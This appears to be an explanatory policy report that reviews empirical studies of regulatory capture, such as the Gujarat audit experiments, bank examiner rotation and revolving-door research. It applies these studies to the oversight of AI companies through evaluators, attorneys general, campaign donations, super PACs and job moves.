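Another researcher, Adam Zelizer, ran an experiment closer to actual voting, studying how briefings affected legislators' positions on real bills. In the Niskanen Center's interview *policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, where he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. He chose four of the bills at random for each legislator, so their existing interests could not determine which briefings they received. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, presents the experiment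 as an optimistic account of lawmakers. That optimism depends on the quality of the briefings, however, because a legislator who listens to a well-informed caucus may also listen to a well-informed lobbyist. The briefings also came from an organized group within the legislature, which may have earned more trust than an outsider would.

### Auditors who work for the plants they check

Officials often rely on inspectors or private auditors to measure a danger, and the honesty of those people limits how well even a willing official can do the job. The best experimental evidence on that honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor since 1996. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

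As safeguards, Gujarat's rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from keeping a client for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors for false reports. Yet *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the plants and the auditors all said the system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants under the existing rules reported paying only about 24,000 on average. Some auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements.

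The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the existing rules. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
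- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the existing rules, so what auditors reported could be compared with what was probably true. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but only 41% were according to the repeat readings. Auditors reported levels just below the limit for 73% of the plants, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Apparently they preferred to make up numbers that were low enough to pass but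 not so low that they would attract attention.

The table shows how the reform changed this. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an estimate, and an effect less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Pollution levels are in standard deviations, which measure how widely readings normally vary.

| Outcome | Existing rules | Effect of the reform | Standard error |
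|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | −23.4 percentage points | 3.9 |
| Auditor's reading minus repeat reading | −0.304 standard deviations | +0.210 | 0.073 |
| Pollution about six months after the last audit visits | 0.076 standard deviations | −0.211 | 0.099 |
| Actual readings within the limit after the trial | 57.3% | +2.7 percentage points | 2.7 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% but did not stop. Under the new rules, auditors still reported readings just below the particulate limit for 39% of plants, while only 14% of the repeat readings were in that range.

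Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance for plants under the new rules than for plants under the old ones, with a standard error of 2.2. So the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This shows that a firm's reputation or character was a poor guide to the honesty of its reports, though it doesn't quite prove that the same individuals behaved differently, because a firm can employ several teams.

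The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the existing rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimated effect to −0.114 (standard error 0.058). Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive. The regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a page from IGC, the research organization that supported the project.

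### Four changes at once

The trial cannot show how much any single reform, including ending payment by the audited companies, contributed to auditors' honesty, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The central fund itself changed both the source of the auditors' pay and the amount, which nearly doubled. The researchers can rule out that audit firms reported honestly simply because they had more money, since firms working in both groups had the extra money whichever group they were reporting on. But auditors may have become more careful because they had a better-paid job to lose.

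The researchers doubt that the parts would have worked alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the money and continue inventing numbers, or return some of it to the plant. If somebody checked the readings but plants still chose the auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business. With random assignment but no fixed fee, the auditor and the plant could agree on a price too low to pay for real measurements.

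There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus worked. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by 0.257 standard deviations (standard error 0.092) when the bonus began. The bonus started for everyone in the group at once, so the jump could also be due to something else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year. Repeat readings may also have had an effect by themselves, since firms under the existing rules reported more accurately after a recent repeat reading.

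The package resembles the remedies in Laffont and Tirole's model of an agency that can hide what it learns. Random assignment and central pay made it harder for a plant to reward a friendly auditor with repeat business. The repeat readings made false reports more likely to be caught, and the bonus paid auditors for reporting the truth. The trial supports the combination, but it doesn't show that a reformer can adopt only the politically easiest part. It also lasted only two years, and plants or auditors might eventually have found a way to collude with the colleges.

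### More inspections, and who decides where they go

The same regulator also sends its own inspectors, who are public officials. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether more visits by these inspectors would reduce pollution. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the sample was 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to more frequent inspections and made no change for the other 479. The inspection rate doubled in the first group, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random.

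Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

The 2018 paper uses a mathematical model of the regulator to separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of how plants were chosen. Officials focused heavily on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst might get ten. According to the model, inspections of plants that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

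Random assignment was useful in the auditor trial because it stopped plants from picking lenient auditors, but wasteful in the inspection trial because it stopped officials from using what they knew. A rule meant to protect officials from company influence could therefore do harm if it also prevented them from concentrating on the most dangerous company.

The threefold figure comes from simulations with a model that assumes the regulator targets inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible, so it doesn't account for officials who use their discretion to spare a friend's factory. Officials' own inspections found more extreme violators, which suggests that these officials mostly used their discretion well, but doesn't show that officials under heavier pressure from industry would do the same. Even in Gujarat, officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and better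 monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

### Measuring an AI model twice

Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, and AI developers would do the same under the Illinois bill. The conflict of interest is the same in both cases, and Duflo and colleagues believe that it exists in every market for outside audits. This suggests that developers should not choose and pay the people who check their work, but the remedy used in Gujarat is harder to transfer to AI.

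The Gujarat reform relied on repeat readings, in which a second team could go to the same chimney, use the same method and compare its result with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic meter. Tests of an AI model's dangerous capabilities have few agreed limits. Their results can also depend on how long the testers try, which tools they give the model and how they phrase their requests, so two honest teams may reach different answers. A bonus for matching the second team's result would reward agreement even if both teams had overlooked the same danger.

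Some parts of an AI audit are much easier to repeat than others. A second evaluator can check whether the first actually ran the tests, whether the same version of a model gets a similar score on the same questions, and whether a company followed a procedure it had promised to. Random repeat checks of this work would probably discourage invented results much as they did in Gujarat. No instrument can measure the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so an auditor's judgment about that risk would remain much harder to verify.

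Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and a visit took about a day. An AI evaluator who has to learn a developer's systems needs much longer, and only a few organizations may be able to do the evaluation. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would save work in AI too, but they would give evaluators and developers more time to become friendly or discuss future jobs.

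Honest audits would not have cleaned up Gujarat's plants if the regulator had been powerless. It could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it used its harshest measures mainly against the worst polluters. It imposed them in under 10% of cases where a plant's pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better evaluators would tell the American safety institute more about frontier models, but the institute cannot stop a release. A developer might therefore have little reason to fix the problems the evaluators found, unless it feared publicity, a lawsuit or action by an official with more power.

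## Statistical studies of regulators' careers, selection and strictness

Experiments like the ones in Gujarat are rare, because governments seldom pick regulators by lottery and companies never hire them that way. To study how careers, elections or local loyalties affect officials, researchers mostly have to use records of ordinary decisions, and simple comparisons of those records can be badly misleading. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which put it under a different federal regulator, after its previous regulators had become more critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans. If risky lenders gather under one regulator, its records will show many bad loans whether the regulator was soft or lenders merely expected it to be.

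### Two supervisors for the same banks

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studies American banks that could not choose which examiner came next. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on matters such as capital, loan quality and management. A bad rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and block a merger. Because the supervisors alternate on a set schedule, a bank in trouble is no more likely to be examined by a federal supervisor than by a state one.

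The researchers followed the same banks through successive examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. A switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

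One weakness of the fixed schedule is that banks can prepare for the stricter federal examiners. The researchers found some signs that banks adjusted their books in the six months before a federal examination, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. They also cannot rule out that federal examiners gave harsher ratings because they expected state examiners to be lenient next time.

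The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials the study found lenient, objected strongly to an early draft. In a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012), it argued that state and federal examiners share information constantly and often work together, so a joint rating can't be credited to one agency. The result held in the 2013 version, which left out the larger banks that the agencies examine jointly. In any case, coordination should narrow the gap between state and federal ratings, so it is unlikely to explain a large one.

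CSBS also objected that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one, which is harder to answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks were more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had previously rated them worse than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the federal bailout money. But nobody assigned lenient supervisors to states at random, and the researchers concede that a healthy economy may need some banks to get into trouble. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the federal examiners were right more often.

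Other researchers rely on this result in *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which uses the rotation to study the effect of strict supervision early in the 2008 financial crisis. The paper takes state regulators' leniency as a premise, so it does not independently replicate the finding.

### Why the state supervisors were softer

To find the reason, Agarwal and colleagues examined which states had the widest gaps, and when. Local unemployment mattered most. When it was one standard deviation higher, state supervisors were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. Weak house prices had a similar but smaller effect. State supervisors apparently didn't want to put pressure on banks when local jobs and lending were already at risk, even though banks most needed scrutiny then.

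Some resources mattered too. States that spent a larger share of their supervision budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the budget per dollar of assets made no clear difference.

The researchers found no support for corruption or the revolving door as explanations. They used online résumés to estimate the share of each state's examiners who later took jobs in finance. If examiners went easy on banks to win jobs, states with a higher share should have been more lenient, but they were stricter.

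This test is weaker than it looks because the researchers also used the same share to measure examiners' quality, reasoning that financial firms hire good examiners. If able examiners are strict and job-seeking examiners are lenient, the two effects could partly cancel out, and a single number could not separate them. A statewide share also can't show whether an examiner went easy on the bank that later hired them.

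The explanation for the gap in ratings changed between versions of the paper. In a January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The version published in 2014, *Inconsistent Regulators*, finds no support for regulators' self-interest as an explanation and says that resources mattered only "to some extent". The gap itself appears in every version, so it deserves more confidence than any explanation of it.

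If the final account is right, officials can be unreliable without being captured. A supervisor who is independent of a bank may still apply the rules inconsistently, for example by sparing the bank to protect local jobs.

### SEC lawyers who went to work for the defense

An official who hopes for a job in the private sector could plausibly go easy on a potential employer, or be as tough as possible to show off skills that an employer would pay for.

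deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested them on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

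The lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but their other outcomes were much the same. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Each additional case in the sample that a firm had defended was associated with 28% higher damages in the cases its future recruit had handled for the SEC. Those cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. Defense firms seem to have hired the lawyers who had been hardest on companies like their clients.

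The main weakness of this design is that it can't fully separate talent from effort. A gifted lawyer may win bigger cases and also get better job offers, without working any harder to get an offer. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and the results held, but such adjustments don't capture all of a lawyer's ability. The researchers argue that the distinction hardly matters for policy, since these lawyers got tough results either way. But it does matter when considering a ban on such moves. If the hope of a job makes lawyers work harder, a ban would reduce their effort, whereas if talent explains the pattern, a ban would mean that fewer talented people joined.

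A second threat to the study's findings is that it could not detect the favor a company would value most, a dropped investigation, because the SEC does not disclose which companies it investigated and then left alone. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before a case reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, argue that the leaders who set the agency's agenda pose more of a risk than ordinary staff, whose work is reviewed by several levels of colleagues. A study of trial lawyers would not detect influence at the leadership level.

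SEC lawyers also had outside employers only on the side that defends companies. According to an article in ProMarket, they do not move to the leading firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, although the work is similar and pays well. If they often did, SEC lawyers could seek a well-paid job without needing to please anyone who defends companies.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

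*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) looks for favors to particular employers. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join the law firms that file applications. The office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each specialist unit, so an examiner can't pick the easy ones from a favorite firm. The researchers linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later jobs.

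Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. The estimate held when the researchers controlled for each examiner's general leniency and the general quality of each firm's applications, so it reflects how particular examiners treated particular firms.

An examiner might still favor a firm for innocent reasons, such as admiration for its work, and later apply there for the same reasons. Tabakovic and Wollmann made several checks on this possibility:

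- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. These firms never hired them but might have.
- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Admiration for a firm should not depend on the state of the job market.
- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were also more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern.

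The favored patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards. This could happen without a secret deal, because an examiner may avoid annoying people they will soon ask for a job, and supervisors were too busy to review most decisions closely.

The table sets the main career findings against the two accounts.

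| Finding | Account it supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers who joined specialist defense firms had got tougher outcomes | Toughness to show skill | Talent may explain both the outcomes and the job offers |
| Some outcomes were weaker if those lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff | Leniency to win a job | The pattern appears in only some outcomes |
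| Patent examiners were more generous to future employers, especially when firms were hiring | Leniency to win a job | Some examiners may have had other reasons to prefer these firms |
| Other patents come from the same examiners, and later patents cite those 6% to 9% more often than their colleagues' | Toughness to show skill, weakly | Examiners who leave may differ from those who stay |
| States whose bank examiners more often moved into finance were stricter | Toughness to show skill | The number of moves may only measure examiners' ability |

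Both accounts can be true of the same official. Suppose a typical official would fine each of ten companies $10 million. Another official fines nine of them $12 million each but fines the tenth, a likely future employer, only $4 million. This official's fines total $112 million instead of $100 million, so they are 12% higher on average. A study that compares averages would miss the favor, which a study of the tenth company would find. The SEC study looked for some favors of this kind, for example to law firms that had worked alongside the future employer, and mostly found none, but its sample was far smaller than the patent study's.

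Tabakovic and Wollmann's results support closer review of decisions that affect an examiner's likely future employer more strongly than they support restrictions on examiners' later jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that governments should impose such restrictions, which could discourage good people from joining and might reduce the effort of those who did.

### Elected and appointed regulators

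Voters elect the commissioners who set electricity prices in some American states, and politicians appoint them in others. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that the method of selection affects whether regulators favor consumers or the industry. Voters weigh many issues when choosing a governor, such as taxes, schools and crime, and few will decide on the basis of electricity regulation. The governor can therefore appoint commissioners who please the industry while losing almost no votes. When commissioners are elected separately, regulation is the only important issue, so candidates have reason to side with consumers.

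Besley and Coate compared electricity prices in 40 states that kept the same method of selecting regulators from 1960 to 1997. After adjusting for costs and population, they found that households paid less in states with elected regulators. In a later summary, Besley puts the difference at around $60 per household per year in 1992 prices. He also cites a study of 1985 data that found lower telephone rates in states with elected commissioners.

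None of the 40 states changed its method, so the study could not compare the same state under both methods. States that elect regulators may differ in other ways that also lower prices, such as a stronger tradition of consumer politics. Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, tried to account for why states choose elections and found that electing the judges who review rates still mattered, but electing regulators did not. Other tests that account for the same problem have found lower rates with elected regulators, so the question remains open.

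Lower prices also aren't always in the public interest. A commissioner who wins votes by keeping rates down may leave a utility too little money for maintenance, and voters may not notice until the power fails. As in Peltzman's model, an official who needs votes has more reason to deliver what voters notice, such as a smaller bill, than to prevent a rare catastrophe.

### From utility commissioners to attorneys general

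Most states elect their attorney general, but that doesn't necessarily make the office a reliable check on AI companies. Besley and Coate's argument depends on an election about one subject, and an attorney general's election covers many. A voter who wants AI developers treated strictly may still prefer a candidate who opposes this, because of that candidate's record on crime or consumer fraud.

A researcher could study attorneys general by counting the multistate actions they join and comparing the counts with their party, their donors and their later campaigns for higher office. These influences would be hard to separate. Suppose that attorneys general who take money from technology companies join 30% of the actions against such companies, and that those who take none join 60%. This difference would not show that the money made them more lenient. If companies give mainly to members of one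 party, and members of that party join 30% of the actions with or without the money, the donations had no effect. Comparing attorneys general within each party would help, but any remaining difference could still arise because companies donate to candidates who already agree with them.

Ambition is also hard to interpret, because an attorney general who wants to become governor needs both publicity, which a lawsuit against a famous company provides, and donors, who may dislike the lawsuit. The count of actions is a crude measure, since an office that runs an investigation for two years counts the same as one that adds its name on the last day. For AI, signatures on letters would be some evidence that an office is willing to act, but would show little about how much work it is prepared to do.

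### Applying the studies to AI companies

The bank study's finding about local economies is probably the one that best applies to AI. California's budget already depends partly on investment in AI companies, and the behavior of bank supervisors suggests that state officials would be more tempted to be lenient in a recession, when the state could least afford to lose that investment. Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November 2026, while the money was still coming in, so the lawsuit doesn't show how his office would behave in a downturn.

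The bank study is also relevant to proposals to let one government's checks replace another's. Before the rotation began, many banks had faced state and federal supervision at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose oversight had not changed, and found that ratings became more lenient once the supervisors took turns. A state that accepted a federal test of an AI model in place of its own examination would save developers some work, but might lose the benefit of having the stricter examiner present every time. Separate lawsuits by several attorneys general do not have this problem, because one office can sue even if another decides not to.

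The relevant career study depends on the official. A government lawyer who sues AI companies is in much the same position as the SEC lawyers, because the likely next employer is a law firm that wants a formidable litigator. A specialist who tests models is closer to a patent examiner, except that the next employer may be the developer whose model is being tested. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the specialist can easily guess which ones might make an offer. However, a team is harder to influence than a lone examiner, and a tester at a safety institute can do less for a developer, because the developer does not need the institute's approval to release a model.

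The financial incentive to leave for industry is probably much larger in AI than in either study. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that a patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024 pay, and that a former examiner with a law degree might start at up to $160,000. A frontier developer can offer a scarce technical specialist several times a government salary, plus shares. Higher industry pay gives officials more reason both to show skill and to avoid giving offense, so we can't infer from the pay gap alone which motive would be stronger. The gap does make experienced staff hard to keep, and in the bank study experience and training mattered more than the number of examiners.

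Researchers may never be able to run comparable studies on AI officials. The patent study covered a million decisions, while the American safety institute had reported just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If half of 40 evaluations concerned the testers' future employers and about 60% of models got a favorable report, the standard error of the difference in favorable rates between the two halves would be about 15 percentage points. Favoritism as large as the patent examiners' would be too small to detect, because only a difference of 30 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

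Researchers studying banks and patents could also compare decisions with later events, because some banks failed and some patents attracted few citations. No AI catastrophe has occurred to show which evaluators were too lenient about catastrophic risk, and one may not occur for years even if evaluators are lenient. Smaller incidents are a partial substitute. If institutes recorded their predictions before each release, researchers could compare them with the break-ins, fraud and injuries that followed, and see whether the errors tended to favor particular companies.

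## Company influence in disclosures, public comments, interviews and surveys

Political committees and lobbyists in the United States must report much of the money they handle, so it is fairly easy to learn which AI companies spend on politics. Records of job moves, letters to agencies and interviews with insiders cover influence that doesn't require payment.

### Gifts to the attorneys general's campaign committees

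Democratic and Republican attorneys general each have a national committee that raises money for their election campaigns. Moore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, found that companies developing AI models had given the two committees more than $2 million since the start of 2025. More than half came in the few months before the article appeared in July 2026 on Sludge, a small news site covering money in politics.

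In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave the Democratic and Republican committees $250,000 each, Meta gave them $200,000 each and Amazon gave them $125,000 each. OpenAI had given each committee $75,000 in the spring of 2025, and it gave the Democratic one another $125,000 in March 2026. Anthropic made its first gift to either committee in May 2026, when it gave the Republican one $250,000.

Companies that gave equally to both parties probably wanted good relations with whoever holds these offices, rather than to change which party holds them. Attorneys general of both parties were investigating or suing AI companies, which gave the companies reason to seek goodwill from each. Anthropic favors stricter rules than most of its rivals, but attorneys general can investigate it too, so its gift deserves the same suspicion as theirs.

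The timing of some gifts looks bad. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Bonta in December 2025 to block a California law on training data disclosure. In January Bonta told xAI to stop distributing sexually explicit deepfakes made with its Grok model, and said he was investigating. In March a judge refused to suspend the disclosure law, and in May xAI made its first gift to the Democratic committee, worth $25,000. But the sum is small, it went to the committee and not to Bonta, and Moore reports no sign that he treated xAI more gently afterwards.

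OpenAI first gave to the Democratic committee in April 2025, six months before two Democrats, Bonta and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, approved its restructuring. But it gave the Republican committee the same amount a month later, although the restructuring didn't need any Republican's approval. Not all of this money is a reaction to AI investigations, since Amazon and Meta gave the Democratic committee about as much as in earlier years. Google's latest gift, however, was far larger than the two $25,000 gifts it made to that committee in 2020.

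In 2014 Eric Lipton of The New York Times used thousands of emails from public records requests to describe how companies' lawyers and lobbyists courted attorneys general through donations, dinners and resort conferences. In one case, a lawyer for the company behind an energy drink approached Missouri's attorney general at a Democratic committee event, and within days the attorney general had ordered his staff to withdraw from a multistate investigation of the company. Donation totals could not have revealed this favor, because an office that drops out of an investigation files nothing in court to compare them with. Lipton found it in the emails, so similar emails would be the records to request from offices that investigate AI companies.

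### Lobbyists in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. Older technology companies spent far more, though on all subjects and not just AI. Meta alone spent over $24 million in 2024. The watchdog group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington grew by 120% from 2022 to 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In the European Union, 77% of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

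These numbers are several years old, and they measure only who was present. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies invite officials to dinners, panels and private meetings. One expert said that legislators feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. An official who hears only a company's public statements may therefore underestimate its opposition to a particular rule. Outsiders who read only those statements may not understand why a popular bill keeps getting weaker.

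### Super PACs on both sides of AI regulation

The largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025, wants light national rules that would override state AI laws. Its backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Public First started a few months later to counter it, and a third group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates the AI industry supports.

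Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. The company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. This condition limits the money's influence less than it seems to, because a nonprofit whose other costs are covered can ask its remaining donors to pay for its election work.

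The table's figures for the two big networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published a few days after the November election. Those for Guardrails Alliance come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting.

| Network | Known backers | Reported spending | Results |
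|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm; Brockman and his wife | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Amodei and other advocates of AI safety | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | Some OpenAI employees, among others | At least $1.3 million in two House races | Both candidates it opposed lost |

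Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%. These rates don't show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. These losses are also weak evidence about the effect of money, because Graham might have lost by more without the help. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits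 Times' *US midterms* describes voters who were furious about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

Spending on a safe seat can't change who wins it, but it may make the winner more willing to take a donor's call. Kalla and Broockman's experiment makes that plausible. Access is especially useful to a group that wants to block legislation. A bill in Congress has to pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the group only has to stop it at one of these points.

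Politicians have not always agreed with the funders who supported them, though. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. These are only public statements, and their votes and the bills they sign will be better evidence.

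Money can also influence policy by helping elect candidates who already agree with the donors. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the broadest state AI laws. Wiener's law was enacted before the group supported him, so the support cannot explain it. But he now has a reason to keep those donors happy, and a good test of his independence would be whether he supports a safety rule that Anthropic opposes.

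The public records are also incomplete. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while Bloomberg Government found $50.8 million in federal filings. The larger number includes nonprofit groups. One of these, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks political spending. Federal filings also don't cover most state elections. Meta committed $65 million to two groups that back candidates for state office, and state legislators write most American AI law.

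### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the state's AI safety law, ran for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Super PACs that favor safety rules spent well over twice as much to help him. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had won with 39% to Bores's 35%.

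A single margin can't separate the effects of the industry's money and the safety money from each other or from everything else in the race, so Bores's loss doesn't show that the industry's money caused his defeat or that the safety money failed. Both of the invented accounts in this table end with him losing by four percentage points.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's margin with no AI money on either side | −10 | −1 |
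| Effect of money spent for him | +8 | +2 |
| Effect of money spent against him | −2 | −5 |
| Actual margin | −4 | −4 |

In account A, Leading the Future wasted its money, because Bores would have lost by two points without its ads. In account B, the ads caused him to lose the nomination, because he would otherwise have won by one point. Some observers argued that the attacks raised his profile, in which case the spending would have helped him.

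There were also good reasons to expect a large deficit from the start. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had worked for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind his campaign, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about the lesson other politicians would draw from it. Transformer compares the group's strategy with that of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent over $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. His defeat was a warning to other legislators. But Brown won in 2026, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million against him.

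The campaign against Bores also hurt the industry. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company involved in the race. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Even so, the campaign may have deterred some politicians from pursuing AI safety bills. A legislator who dropped such a bill that summer would probably not have announced the reason, and no disclosure form would record it.

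### Moves between governments and AI companies

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found ten high-profile revolving-door cases in 100 news articles. Six were in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. In two of the American cases and two of the British ones, an official owned part of a company while in office.

Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, is probably the clearest example of a changed position. He was known as a critic of the technology industry, but he later became a shareholder and adviser of the French developer Mistral, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His financial interest is an obvious explanation, but he may also have believed that France needed a successful AI company of its own, as many French officials without shares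 in Mistral did.

An American case shows how small the visible benefit of hiring a government aide can be. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Wei and colleagues note that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum in 2023. The extra seat may have had nothing to do with the aide, since Microsoft would have been an important guest anyway.

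Some of the job moves most relevant to AI safety involve Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined the company in 2025, after the institute had tested one of Anthropic's models. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the British government for them. Neither move shows that Kelly or Sunak favored a future employer while in office. But the people who now run such institutes can see where their predecessors went, and as with patent examiners, the hope of a similar job could affect their decisions even if no company has offered them one.

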